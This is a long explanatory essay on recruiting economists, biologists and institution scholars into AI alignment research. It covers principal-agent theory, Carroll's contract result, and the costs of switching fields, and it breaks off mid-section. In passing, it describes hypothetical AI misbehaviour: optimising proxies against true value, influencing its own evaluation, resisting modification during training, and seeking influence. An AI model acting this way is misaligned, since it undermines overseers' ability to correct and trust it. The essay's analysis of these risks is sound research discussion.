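# Recruiting Social and Natural Scientists into AI Safety Through a General Alignment Framing

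## What the general alignment framing is and whom it addresses

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Developers seldom write their intentions into a system directly. Instead, they train it to do well on something measurable, such as a score or a cost, and it can succeed on that measure without doing what they intended. In a December 2022 introduction for general readers, Quanta Magazine described a machine that met its objectives by always driving backward. Other cases have harmed people. *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024) cites an algorithm for finding the patients most in need of extra care. It ranked patients by predicted health care costs, so Black patients needed at least one more chronic condition than others before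 it recommended them.

The worry grows with the capability of the system. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most cognitive work and can act on its own. AI risk means the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, above all from people losing control of it. Hadfield and colleagues cite a formal reason to expect trouble, which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. Suppose a system optimises a measure that leaves out some of what people value. At first it shifts resources among the things the measure includes, which may well help. Later it takes resources away from the things the measure omits, and under mild assumptions true value eventually falls while the measure keeps rising. A more capable optimiser can presumably go further into that later phase.

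This reasoning does not depend on the optimiser being a computer. Hadfield and colleagues compare it with a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, who found many organisations rewarding the behaviour they were trying to discourage. People who use the general alignment framing start from that resemblance and present AI alignment as one case of a problem that also arises in markets, firms, states and organisms. Someone wants an intelligent system to serve a chosen goal but cannot dictate everything it does, so they shape whatever determines its lasting behaviour. A founder writes a firm's promotion rules, a breeder decides which dogs will have puppies, and a developer chooses the data and objective used to train a model. A single order to an employee would not count, because it does not change the employee's later behaviour.

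Some people who use this framing also hope it will bring in economists, biologists and scholars of institutions who would otherwise never work on AI risk.

### The framing in use

In 2022, a contributor to an AI safety forum proposed the simplest version of the framing, a "small reframing" in which researchers would think about the alignment of systems in general. The contributor argued that the danger comes from a system's superhuman power, whether or not the system is artificial. A government or an uploaded human with the same power would pose the same alignment problem, and researchers might find answers in the large systems that people already manage. One commenter agreed that institutions pose a natural alignment problem, but doubted that either the arguments for concern about AI or the technical methods would transfer.

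The same year, Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak launched the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. Kulveit is interested in systems that combine humans and AIs, according to *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024). *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022) sets out the founders' programme, starting with the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. There is one such boundary between a developer and its AI system, and another between governments and developers. Most researchers work on one interface and assume that the others will cause no trouble for their solution. The founders thought it quite likely that the problems at different interfaces interact strongly. For instance,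 an AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people would soon affect politics.

Their most general project concerns what they call hierarchical agency. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two rival companies. The founders saw no comparably good mathematics for the relation between a company and the employees who make it up, where each side can shape or exploit the other, and they wanted something like a "vertical game theory". A reader of the announcement pointed out that organisational economists already have a good deal of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors, though much remains unsolved. This existing work is a small argument for involving economists.

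The group is still small. The university's description, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, lists six contributors and methods ranging from machine learning to ecology. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group* records a 2025 grant of about $706,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $306,000 in matching money. One of the six, Nora Ammann, co-founded PIBBSS, a fellowship that pairs scientists from other fields with alignment mentors. In Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*, she described its aim as helping research on parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, and using the results to build safe AI.

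Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the framing in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in the tutorial whose slides supplied the hospital example. Their abstract said that the problem of alignment "is not novel", since economists, political scientists, legal theorists and students of cultural evolution have worked on it for decades if not centuries. They drew a practical lesson from markets. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on people's stated preferences, hoping to make that one model behave well, whereas the designers of a regulated market align the system as a whole. These designers leave firms self-interested and use rules and penalties to make it profitable to create wealth without imposing excessive costs on others. Hadfield (2025) argued in *Alignment is social* that people's judgments of what is acceptable come largely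 from shared institutions, including informal ones like conversation and gossip. On that view, an AI system needs the ability to work out what a community permits and punishes, much as a human newcomer does, and a fixed list of values will not provide that ability.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, carried the generalisation furthest. They defined an alignment system as any system that aspires to bring the future into line with the will of humanity, or of some part of it, including governments, the United Nations, corporations and AI models. In their account, each of these senses what people want, identifies possible actions, predicts their effects, assesses how well those effects match what people want, and executes the best option. They also wrote this as a formula in the style of control theory, in which the best action *a* maximises the sum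 of P(x | a) × φ(x, w) over every future moment and every possible state of the world *x*. Here P is the probability that the action leads to that state, *w* is the sensed will, and φ is how well the state fits that will.

A democratic government senses *w* through votes and polls, and its legislature and executive do the rest. Developers who train a language model on human ratings sense it through the ratings. Konya and colleagues note that predicting and assessing become a single task in the second case, because the ratings concern only the model's outputs. This limitation matters a good deal for advanced AI, whose effects would reach far beyond the text a rater sees. They explained that they wanted a definition this wide because they hoped to connect the long study of institutions that serve many people at once with the much younger study of AI systems that must do so. They called their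 proposals sketches, or even hypotheses.

Much of this activity brings social science to AI researchers rather than bringing social scientists to AI. According to the tutorial's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisers designed it for researchers and practitioners interested in AI alignment, safety and ethics. Hadfield described the 2025 audience as engineers. Even the Prague founders, who valued their access to the evolutionary biologists and anthropologists at their host institute, advertised for people already committed to alignment work. PIBBSS is the clearer case of recruitment. The field is also small. In *Aligning what?*, Shallow Review estimated that the equivalent of five to ten full-time people work on research that treats institutions, markets and cultures as things to align.

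### Warnings and requests

AI safety has two other common ways of asking for help. The most public is the warning about catastrophe. Moore and Gottlieb quote several in *Alignment*, including Alan Turing's expectation that machines would at some stage take control, the March 2023 call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a June 2024 letter that mentions loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Scientists who hear such a warning have to accept that catastrophe is a real possibility, and then work out for themselves how their training is relevant.

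The other is a request for one discipline's skills. For example, in their 2019 essay "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for people who know how to run careful experiments on human judgment. They had in mind a training method in which AI systems debate and a human picks the winner. The AI systems of the time were too weak to debate well, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters.

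Someone who uses the general framing tells economists, more flatteringly, that they have been working on this problem all along. Economists can find that interesting whatever they believe about catastrophe. This makes the framing easier to accept, but it also makes it easier for economists to do so without ever taking much interest in AI.

### What three kinds of scientist would recognise

An economist would see a principal-agent relation, in which one party delegates a task to another whose interests may differ. The usual remedy is a contract that rewards the agent for doing what the principal wants, but no contract covers every situation. Hadfield and colleagues argue that, between people, courts and social norms fill the gaps according to what it was reasonable to think the parties had in mind. They compare an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract. The objective also has gaps,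 but nobody has yet built an equivalent of the court to fill them.

An evolutionary biologist would already be familiar with the major transitions, in which formerly separate units came to live and reproduce as one, such as genes in cells, cells in bodies and insects in colonies. For each transition, biologists ask what stops some of the parts from multiplying at the expense of the whole. According to a 2015 review by Eörs Szathmáry that the tutorial used, the answers for social insects include dominance, punishment and policing. The biologists' question is close to Kulveit's question about wholes and parts, and anyone who assembles many AI agents into one organisation will face some version of it.

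A scholar of institutions would think of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources without exhausting them, and would ask which rules users can enforce on one another when each gains by breaking them. Hadfield and colleagues contrast two fisheries. Lobster fishers keep to trap limits and defend their territories, cutting intruders' traps if necessary. In the New England groundfishery, cheating was rampant, and boats landed forbidden fish under the names of other species. The tutorial's AI example is an assistant whose user asks for a choice of restaurants and then goes to take a shower. The assistant makes a hundred reservations, intending to cancel ninety-nine. It has done what its user wanted, but if every assistant did the same, restaurants would have to stop taking reservations.

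### Four premises and an objection

These questions look alike across fields, but their answers may not be. As an argument for recruiting scientists, the general framing depends on four premises:

1. The knowledge carries over. What these scientists know about markets, organisms and institutions helps with advanced AI, and not only with the systems they learned it from.
2. The framing attracts. It produces counterfactual recruits, meaning people who work on AI risk because of a given programme or appeal and would not have done so without it.
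3. The work stays relevant. Recruits keep to problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe.
4. The framing beats the alternatives. It does better than, for example, giving each discipline a list of specific problems, as the UK-led Alignment Project does.

The consequences depend on which premise is false. If only the fourth is false, the framing still does some good, but funders should prefer something else. If the first is false, attracting more people makes matters worse, because the recruits take up mentors and money that other work could have used.

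The main objection is that recruits will drift towards problems whose solution would not help make advanced AI safe. The framing makes this drift hard to notice, because a political scientist who joins to work on AI and goes back to studying parliaments still counts as working on alignment. Some people in AI safety distrust the whole style of thought. One participant in the dialogue *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023) began from the view that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap".

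Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, raised an early form of the objection in a comment on the Prague group's announcement. He argued that the interface between developers and a single powerful AI system is different in kind from the other interfaces, and far harder and more lethal. In his view, people who cannot make progress there "work on something that looks less unsolvable", and then draw a diagram that connects it to the real problem. Kulveit traced the disagreement to a forecast about whether AI capabilities will grow continuously. If they do, Kulveit argued, no single system will be stronger than the rest of the world combined, politics will have become strange well before the decisive period, and relations among many systems will matter a great deal. Kulveit granted that anyone who expected sudden jumps should be much more pessimistic about the group's work.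 Another reader, who had reacted much as Yudkowsky did, answered that the disagreement did not depend on continuity. If that reader is right, gradual progress in AI would not settle the argument, and the work recruits have gone on to do is better evidence.

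## Which knowledge of economies, organisms and institutions carries over to AI

Some of what social and natural scientists know probably applies to advanced AI. Exact results carry over best because researchers can check each assumption against an AI system, although the most important assumption sometimes fails. Broad lessons about how firms, states and animal populations stay in order carry over less well because they usually depend on facts about people or animals that may not be true of AI.

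### A market, a kennel and a training run

One AI safety researcher has compared these cases using a template of five parts. Anyone who wants to align a system has the system itself and a model of how it works. They also need their goal in a form definite enough to work towards, a theory that connects their choices to the system's lasting behaviour, and the practical know-how to carry those choices out. Three of the researcher's examples fit the template like this:

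| | Market economy | Breeding of hunting dogs | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A human society | A population of dogs | One or more machine learning systems |
| Model | Households and firms, each pursuing its own utility | A population under selection | An optimiser that settles near a locally best score |
| Goal | The highest total of individual utilities | Hunting ability | The training objective |
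| Theory | Classical microeconomics | Genetics | Partial theories of how training works |
| Know-how | Setting up property rights and enforcing them | Running a breeding programme | Carrying out the training procedure |

Managing an economy resembles developing AI in fairly fundamental ways. A government cannot make every household aim at the total welfare of society, and households that did would still face the original problem of how to coordinate. A developer likewise cannot write a goal into the individual numbers that make up a neural network. Both have to set conditions and trust a theory about where the system will end up. In both cases, the system also puts strong pressure on those conditions and may have options that the government or developer overlooked. For instance, firms can enter politics and rewrite the regulations that bind them, which economists have studied for decades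 as regulatory capture. An AI system that influenced its own evaluation would be doing something similar.

The comparison is weakest on theory. Economists can prove that, under stated conditions, trade leads to a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, though not that it maximizes total utility. Breeders can rely on genetics. AI developers have theories that explain some features of training, but none reliably predicts what a trained system will do in circumstances unlike its training. An economist who joins them cannot fill this gap with microeconomics, because it is a theory of households and firms.

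### Speed, correction and precision

The researcher then looked for what makes AI harder to align than the other systems, and one candidate was speed. Human institutions cannot move much faster than the people in them, so a badly written constitution rarely leads to a sudden loss of control. An AI system might carry out plans far faster than its developers can work out what they want. The developers might also get only one chance to set its goal. A founder can revise a company's mission as the company grows, but an AI system that develops fast enough could act on its developers' first attempt before they notice what they left out. The researcher did not think this made AI different in kind. Any solution that works will probably let people keep adjusting the goal, as they do with constitutions and companies.

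Self-modification is also much rarer among people. Americans could in principle use the US Constitution's amendment procedure to change the procedure itself, but the people who carry out the Constitution do not change much. An AI system might rewrite the mechanisms that make it pursue a goal, so its developers would need to know which of its features will survive.

Employees sometimes misread a specification, but they share most of their common sense with whoever wrote it, and a machine might not. This is somewhat less of a worry now, because language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing and usually understand ordinary requests, though a system can understand a request and still not act on it.

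AI developers have one advantage over social reformers and company founders, which is that they can design far more of the system and do much of that work before it acts. Reformers have to change a society while it is running, and a founder can choose a legal structure before hiring anyone but cannot design the employees' minds. However, the same freedom lets developers improve AI quickly, which encourages them to race one another.

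The researcher eventually settled on precision as the difference between AI alignment and these other fields. Officials can write sound economic regulation without a theory of what an agent is, and design courts without reducing ethics to its elements, but developers of very capable AI may need accounts of agency, knowledge and value exact enough to build from. In a reply to a reader, the researcher doubted that any existing discipline is well set up for this, since people who study human values tend to have little contact with engineering, and vice versa.

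This conclusion is open to doubt. Developers have made language models fairly well behaved by training them on people's judgments, without agreeing on a definition of value. It is unclear whether this will be enough for advanced AI. If it isn't, the general alignment framing leads recruits to expect too much. Economists and political scientists have long worked on a related problem, but nobody required them to solve it to the standard AI may need, so they would arrive with a good start but few finished answers.

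### People are the working parts of institutions

The commenter who doubted that ideas about AI would transfer to institutions objected more directly to the 2022 forum proposal, in the thread *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents*. The commenter argued that much of the difficulty comes from how developers might build AI, especially from searching for systems that behave well when tested. Such a search keeps any system that scores well, even one that would behave differently outside the test. The commenter thought that much of the hope also comes from techniques specific to AI. If both claims are right, an expert on parliaments starts with little knowledge of either the danger or the remedies.

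The commenter also considered institutions much less dangerous than advanced AI, because they tend to be weak when they act against interests that their members share. A government needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and can do little that all of them oppose, though governments have done terrible things that only some of their people opposed. An advanced AI that ran its own factories and computers would not need anyone's cooperation. The commenter judged such differences of degree large enough to count as differences in kind. This is a serious problem for the first premise, since much of what social scientists know about restraining the powerful assumes that the powerful need other people's cooperation.

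Another commenter in the thread pointed out that every superhuman agent so far consists of people talking to one another. Organisations surpass individuals by having many members, but they still think at human speed and with human quality, and AI may surpass people in number, speed and quality. Someone replied that groups of people are already badly misaligned, and gave the owners of large capital as an example. The commenter agreed, and claimed only that an organisation is easier to align because it is made of people.

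Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal for giving AI the same advantage. Developers train a system to imitate a person, arrange many copies of it as a bureaucracy, train a new system to imitate the whole bureaucracy, and repeat. Scholars of bureaucracy could contribute directly to this, provided the imitations are good. If each copy departs slightly from the person it imitates, the errors may well grow with every round, and research on real ministries would do little to fix them.

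In some other respects AI is easier to handle than an institution. Developers can copy an AI system, test it in a thousand invented emergencies, and improve it through small calculated adjustments to millions of settings. They have also made some progress in reading its internal workings. Nobody can do these things with a ministry or read its officials' thoughts, so a scientist who reasoned only from institutions would overlook some of the best tools available.

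### Learning from several intelligent systems at once

Ammann, the PIBBSS co-founder, gave a more general reason to expect knowledge to carry over in her 2023 dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. She started from the premise that researchers have no direct access to the kinds of AI system that worry them most. But if intelligent behaviour follows certain principles whatever a system's size and material, researchers can look for those principles in systems they can study, such as brains and economies, and compare what they find. Ammann called this triangulation. A principle that appears in several very different systems is less likely to be a peculiarity of one of them.

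Triangulation works best when the systems compared are independent of one another. Brains, ant colonies, firms and markets are not, because brains are parts of evolved organisms and the other three are made up of such organisms. A principle they share may reflect that common origin, in which case it need not apply to a neural network. Researchers can test whether some of these principles apply to existing AI systems, which makes triangulation more reliable but also reduces the need for it.

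Habryka was sympathetic to studying intelligence in existing systems but doubted that complex-systems research was a good way to do it. He thought that people make progress together when they share a method for settling disputes, as experimenters and mathematicians do, and that interdisciplinary work often starts without one. Ammann replied that the better work does have shared methods, mostly mathematical tools from physics and network science. Her example was complexity economics, whose practitioners model people who differ and learn, rather than assuming that everyone is rational and alike and that markets are in equilibrium. Habryka thought this sounded good but asked whether it works.

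Ammann offered hopes for ongoing research more than results. She mentioned several projects, including the Prague group's work on hierarchical agency and an attempt to describe the mechanisms of deception and power-seeking well enough that people could recognise them in unfamiliar forms, which might help in testing AI systems. She conceded that there were fewer visible successes than she would have predicted, and that this lowered her opinion of the approach a little. She also declined to defend complex systems research as a field, since some work under that label is hollow.

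Habryka also made a concession after coming across the economic complexity index, which is said to predict growth in income per person 5 to 20 times better than standard measures of governance, competitiveness and education. He suspected a trick, searched for a debunking, found none, and concluded that there was more to it than he had thought. That counts in favour of complexity economics, but it has no obvious bearing on AI.

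The work that Habryka himself called useful is more relevant. He said that Yudkowsky's analysis of evolution as an analogue of AI training had affected him a great deal. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans came to want other things and invented contraception, so a process that selects for one result can produce minds that pursue another. AI training is similar in that developers reward behaviour and do not directly choose the motives behind it. It also differs considerably from evolution, because developers can watch a system during training and stop when they like. The analogy therefore identifies a way training can go wrong, but not how likely that is. Habryka also liked Steven Byrnes's use of neuroscience to study alignment.

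Neither case offers much support for the argument about recruitment, because Yudkowsky is not a biologist and Byrnes trained as a physicist. Both took what they needed from another science because they were interested in AI. Habryka had suggested something like this at the start of the dialogue, when he said that people usually overvalue expertise and that general ability explains most of the variation in what people contribute. As an example, he said that researchers win Nobel Prizes in two fields fairly often, which is wrong, since only Marie Curie has won in two sciences. Ammann reasonably answered that a programme need not choose between ability and variety of background.

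A reader of the dialogue proposed a better test. Researchers would agree on what counts as a good answer to a single problem, then model the problem in the same software using several disciplines' methods to see which did best. Without such comparisons, the argument has to rest on individual cases, such as the one below from the economics of contracts.

### A contract for an agent with unknown options

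*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared AI alignment to incomplete contracting, a comparison the 2024 tutorial later used. It proposed research on AI that could use the norms and institutions around it to fill gaps in its instructions, just as a gardener would not burn leaves against a customer's house even if the contract never mentioned fire. It also identified technical results from economics that might be useful. These results test the first premise better than the analogy does, because one can see exactly where they fail.

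In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll published a result on how a principal should pay an agent who may have options the principal doesn't know about. The result seems especially relevant to AI.

Suppose a firm pays its agent a share of the output it measures. The firm knows of one thing the agent could do, which is work that yields 100 and costs the agent 25 in effort. If the firm were sure the agent had no other option, it would offer a share just above a quarter, which would cover the agent's effort and leave the firm nearly 75. But suppose the agent can also produce 4 with no effort. At the same share, that pays the agent about 1, while the work pays almost nothing after effort. The agent chooses the easy option, and the firm gets about 3.

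A larger share protects the firm, and the amount of protection is easy to work out:

1. By doing the known work, the agent can always earn 100*s* − 25.
2. The agent will therefore switch only to an option that pays at least that much. Effort never costs less than nothing, so an option with measured output *E* must satisfy *sE* ≥ 100*s* − 25, which means *E* ≥ 100 − 25/*s*.
3. The firm keeps the fraction 1 − *s* of the output. Whatever the agent does, the firm receives at least (1 − *s*)(100 − 25/*s*), which multiplies out to 125 − 100*s* − 25/*s*.
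4. This guarantee is largest when *s* = 1/2, and it then equals 25.

With a half share, the known work is worth 25 to the agent. An option that takes no effort must produce at least 50 to match that, which leaves the firm with at least 25. This guarantee is well below the 75 the firm might have hoped for, but it holds for every option in the model, including those nobody has thought of.

Carroll proved that the firm cannot improve on this guarantee with a more elaborate contract, such as one with bonuses and thresholds, as long as the agent never has to pay the firm. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) states the theorem in general form. If the principal knows only some of the agent's actions, and the full set may be any larger set containing them, then a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share *s* of output, gives the best worst case. *Mechanism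 Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) attributes this to the fixed ratio between the principal's gain and the agent's, (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is one to one in the example. Because of this ratio, any unknown action that benefits the agent must also benefit the principal.

People who work on alignment would like a guarantee of this kind, but it has a drawback. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* also reports on a version in which the principal knows only the average result of each action. In that version, the worst-case gap between a linear contract and the best possible one grows in proportion to the number of actions, so it could be very large for an AI agent, which has many actions open to it.

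The problem is worse if the agent has another option that the firm did not foresee. This option yields a measured output of 100, takes no effort, and does 1,000 worth of harm that the firm does not measure. The agent earns 50 from it, compared with 25 from the known work, so the agent takes it. The firm receives 100, pays out 50, suffers the harm, and ends up at −950. Changing the share would not help, because at any positive share the agent prefers to get the same measured output with less effort.

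Carroll's theorem is still correct, because it assumes that no such option exists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which leads the Alignment Project, singles out this assumption in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda. The theorem leaves out actions that could severely harm the principal, such as corporate sabotage, and AISI says researchers should not leave them out when the agent is an AI. The institute asks which mechanism is best when making harm less likely also makes the model less useful.

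In the example, suppose the harmful option exists with probability *p*, and otherwise the agent has only the known work. The firm then expects 50(1 − *p*) − 950*p*, or 50 − 1,000*p*, and should hire the agent only if *p* is below 5 percent. Most employers never make this calculation because their employees mostly dislike hurting people, fear arrest, and could do only limited damage. Nobody can yet be confident that the same is true of advanced AI.

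Here the reasoning carries over without its reassuring conclusion, which seems a fairly good result for the first premise. One can check the theorem without believing that an AI system is like an employee, and the theorem's failure leaves a well-defined problem that an economist may be better placed to solve than a machine learning engineer. Claiming that economists already know how to align powerful agents would go much further.

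### What economists would have to change

Recent work extends the principal-agent comparison and suggests that some other standard assumptions also need replacing. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces misalignment to badly specified objectives, unequal information, and conflicts among the people whose interests are at stake. Economists already distinguish several information problems. An employer may be unable to see whether an employee is working, judge the employee's ability before hiring, or prove in court what both of them know happened. Similar problems can arise with AI. For example, nobody can follow every step of an AI agent that takes thousands of actions.

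LaCroix also points out that human agents have their own interests, whereas an AI system has only the objective people program into it. With people, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. If the principal could observe everything, a suitable contract would in theory make even a selfish employee behave well, and a devoted employee may still do the wrong thing for lack of information. With AI, a badly specified objective can cause the problem by itself, and nobody knows how to specify an objective completely.

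The claim that people program an AI system's values is questionable for trained systems. Developers choose what to reward, but as the evolution example suggests, the system might come to pursue something else. If advanced AI has aims that nobody chose, it will look more like the employee with private interests, and the economics will fit better than LaCroix allows. Even then, economists would have to adjust to a principal who can change what the agent wants, because most of their models keep the agent's preferences fixed. AISI points out that developers can modify an AI system's preferences in response to what it does, so a system that knows it is in training may try to avoid being changed. An employee on probation has a similar reason to behave well, but the employer cannot retrain what the employee wants.

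LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, in which institutions keep negotiating how well aligned a system should be, for whom, and what to give up for it. That is plausible for the systems LaCroix discusses, such as software that uses biased arrest records to direct police patrols. It is less helpful for a system that people could no longer correct, because institutions would have no way to make the system follow what they agreed.

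Economists also usually assume that an agent responds to pay. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this as something to measure, because a contract gives an AI system an incentive only if the system's behaviour can change in response to it. The setting is a personal assistant that works for the same user over many weeks, under a contract that covers how long the assistant stays in service, how much memory it retains and what reputation it has. This correction is sensible, because otherwise a researcher could derive a contract that is excellent in theory but has no effect on the system's behaviour.

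Some of the work has also become more practical. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield as mostly a conceptual framework, and turns the same idea into an optimisation problem with a method that developers can use. The language model is the agent and the reward is its contract. A mathematical term in the problem keeps the model's choices spread out, whereas a textbook agent would simply take the action with the highest reward, and this changes which reward is best. The method steers a language model's answers while it is in use, which is still well short of controlling a system more capable than its developers.

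Economic models of contracts normally assume that somebody has the power to keep enforcing them. This assumption looks the hardest to replace, since nobody has that power in the scenario that worries people most. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the economics to a scenario described by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in which AI systems pursue crude proxies for what people want or seek influence for themselves. The economics supports part of this scenario. When interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect, agents can collect agency rents, gains they keep because the principal cannot fully control them. But the main loss in the scenario comes later, outside any principal-agent relationship, and humans might be richer than before while holding a shrinking share of influence over the future.

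*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes avoiding the need for constant enforcement by building the institution into the AI system. In the economics that Chai draws on, property rights make theft more expensive than trade, so most people behave well without a police officer beside them, even though they are no less greedy. Chai compares today's training methods, in which people or other models judge a system's outputs and correct it, to a city with police and no property rights. Chai instead proposes a system of five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. A module that misbehaves would lose some of its share.

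Chai bases the design on the work of three economists. Ronald Coase explained firms by the cost of using markets, and Chai takes from this the rule that there should be enough modules to compete usefully, but not so many that running the competition uses up the gains. Chai draws on Armen Alchian's work on property rights to recommend clear boundaries between modules, so that people can trace a failure to the module responsible. Steven Cheung treated customs and courtesies as transactions too, and Chai uses this to argue that the right structure makes a separate ethics module unnecessary. Humans would still design the modules, set the rules and monitor the results. The design aims only to make misalignment costly, detectable and correctable.

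The proposal has two weaknesses. Developers do not build the leading language models from modules with separate interests, so they would have to redesign AI to resemble an economy before the economics applied. Chai also admits an earlier worry that competition reveals economic costs and not moral ones, so that cheating might be cheaper for a module than complying. Chai's answer, following Cheung, is to define the market broadly enough to include norms. But that definition does not deter cheating unless someone notices the harm and charges the module for it. Carroll's contract has the same problem, because the agent pays nothing for harm that the firm does not measure. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) at least avoids the need for a redesign by applying institutional principles to populations of AI agents that are already separate.

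## Why the framing might attract scientists whom warnings about AI do not

An economist who could improve on Carroll's contract still has to decide that the problem is worth several years of work. People who favour the general alignment framing expect it to help with that decision, mainly by making the change of subject look smaller. This hope is reasonable, since changing subject demands a lot from scientists and money compensates for it rather poorly. But nobody seems to have tested the framing on the scientists it is meant to attract, and many economists have recently started working on advanced AI without it.

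### What a change of subject costs

A political scientist who has spent fifteen years studying parliaments knows which questions are still open, has colleagues who will read drafts and write references, and can show a grant committee a record of finishing similar projects. Most of that loses its value in AI safety. The first papers will take longer, political science journals may not publish them, and a department may give them little weight in promotion decisions.

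In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers lists further obstacles from biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Specialised knowledge also affects which new ideas scientists look for and how they judge them. Scientists have preferences about their work too, so some would refuse to move even if it took no money or effort.

A warning about AI reduces none of these obstacles. A scientist could accept it completely and still conclude that somebody with better training should do the work. The coronavirus pandemic gives a rough idea of how many researchers change their focus in an emergency. *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects* reports a survey of about 800 researchers, of whom 23.2 percent changed their focus to pandemic-related research and 71.8 percent did not. AI safety would change greatly if it attracted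 even a small fraction of that share of scientists. However, the pandemic was already under way, and many researchers could presumably study its effects on their own subject without learning a new one.

The general framing is supposed to reduce what scientists give up by moving into AI safety. A biologist who studies policing in insect colonies could keep the same question and much of the same mathematics, add populations of AI agents as another case, and perhaps publish in the same journals. The biologist's skills would still be useful, and colleagues in the field would still recognise the work.

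The general framing may also change who counts as a newcomer to alignment. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay and colleagues found that contributions from outsiders surged after a field lost a leading scientist. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge that scientist, not because the scientist controlled funding or journals. Economists who hear that they have been working on alignment all along might feel less like intruders, though this is only an analogy.

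### The price of a small change of direction

Myers estimated how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on, using evidence from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. The NIH lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it also issues calls for work on narrow subjects such as paediatric brain tumours, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each call.

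Scientists who apply to a funding call usually have to move some distance from their earlier work. Myers measured that distance by comparing the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications, giving extra weight to rare topics that appeared in both. Myers then used the pattern of who applied to which calls to infer how much expected funding would make up for a given distance.

According to Myers's working-paper abstract, reprinted by Marginal Revolution in *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in practice, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or about an extra $1 million a year. That extra $1 million is more than the whole Prague group received in its 2025 grant. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), an account for general readers, estimates that a 30 percent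 change in a scientist's work would cost roughly $4 million in expectation, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

One of Myers's illustrations starts with an economist who has just published on economies of scale in drug discovery. Projects within one standard deviation of that economist's average next step include studies of alliances between drug companies and of how Medicare affects pharmaceutical research. These are modest changes of subject, and a move to AI alignment would presumably be much larger.

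A call's closeness to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), which summarizes the paper, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also compared scientists who had submitted proposals of equal quality but had different chances of winning because of budget constraints unrelated to them. The winners published more, and their work was closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. However, more productive scientists seem to pursue the targeted grants, and Myers thinks this may more than offset the extra cost.

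Myers's findings support recruiting through a framing less strongly than they first appear to, because Myers measured the distance between one body of research and another, and a framing changes only how far away the new subject seems. If distance matters so much more than money, an appeal that shortened the actual distance could achieve what no AI safety fund can afford.

Sometimes the general framing is enough. An economist may not know that alignment includes the problem of paying an agent with unknown and possibly harmful options, so it is useful to tell them that moving into the field would take less work than they thought. Other scientists would have much more to learn. A fisheries scholar who wants to help with advanced AI will have to learn how developers train and test models, and a flattering description of the field only delays their finding this out. The scholar can then do that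 learning, leave, or settle on a version of the problem close to their old work.

Myers's results give some reason to expect the last of these. The scientists who respond most readily to a call are those who need to change their research least, so an appeal that asks for little change will probably attract people who then change little. This is also true of grants, but a funder at least specifies what it wants before it pays.

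The dollar figures probably overstate the cost for some of the people the framing addresses, because a theoretical economist, for example, has no laboratory to re-equip. A theorist's main obstacles to changing research direction are likely to be skill, reputation and taste.

### How the work fares after the move

Scientists who do move into AI safety may be at a disadvantage. *The pivot penalty in research*, which Hill and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, found that when researchers move from one research community to another, their work is less likely to be published and attracts fewer citations. According to Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, the Nature study supports the explanation that this happens because researchers leave their expertise, reputation and professional networks behind in the old community.

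That is a problem for recruiting through a framing, because the penalty comes after the recruit has agreed to work on alignment. A persuasive description of alignment does not make a referee think better of the resulting paper. A long enough grant, by contrast, can pay for the slow years. The framing helps only to the extent that it leads recruits to problems where their expertise applies, or lets them keep publishing where people already know them.

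If the penalty came only from what established scientists leave behind, AI safety could avoid it by recruiting beginners. Xiang and colleagues tested whether beginners also face a penalty, using all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. They found that 38.5 percent of applicants wanted to enter a different subject from their previous degree. They measured the size of each move by how much the published abstracts of the two subjects differed, and controlled for grades, test scores, demographic characteristics and the selectivity of the programme.

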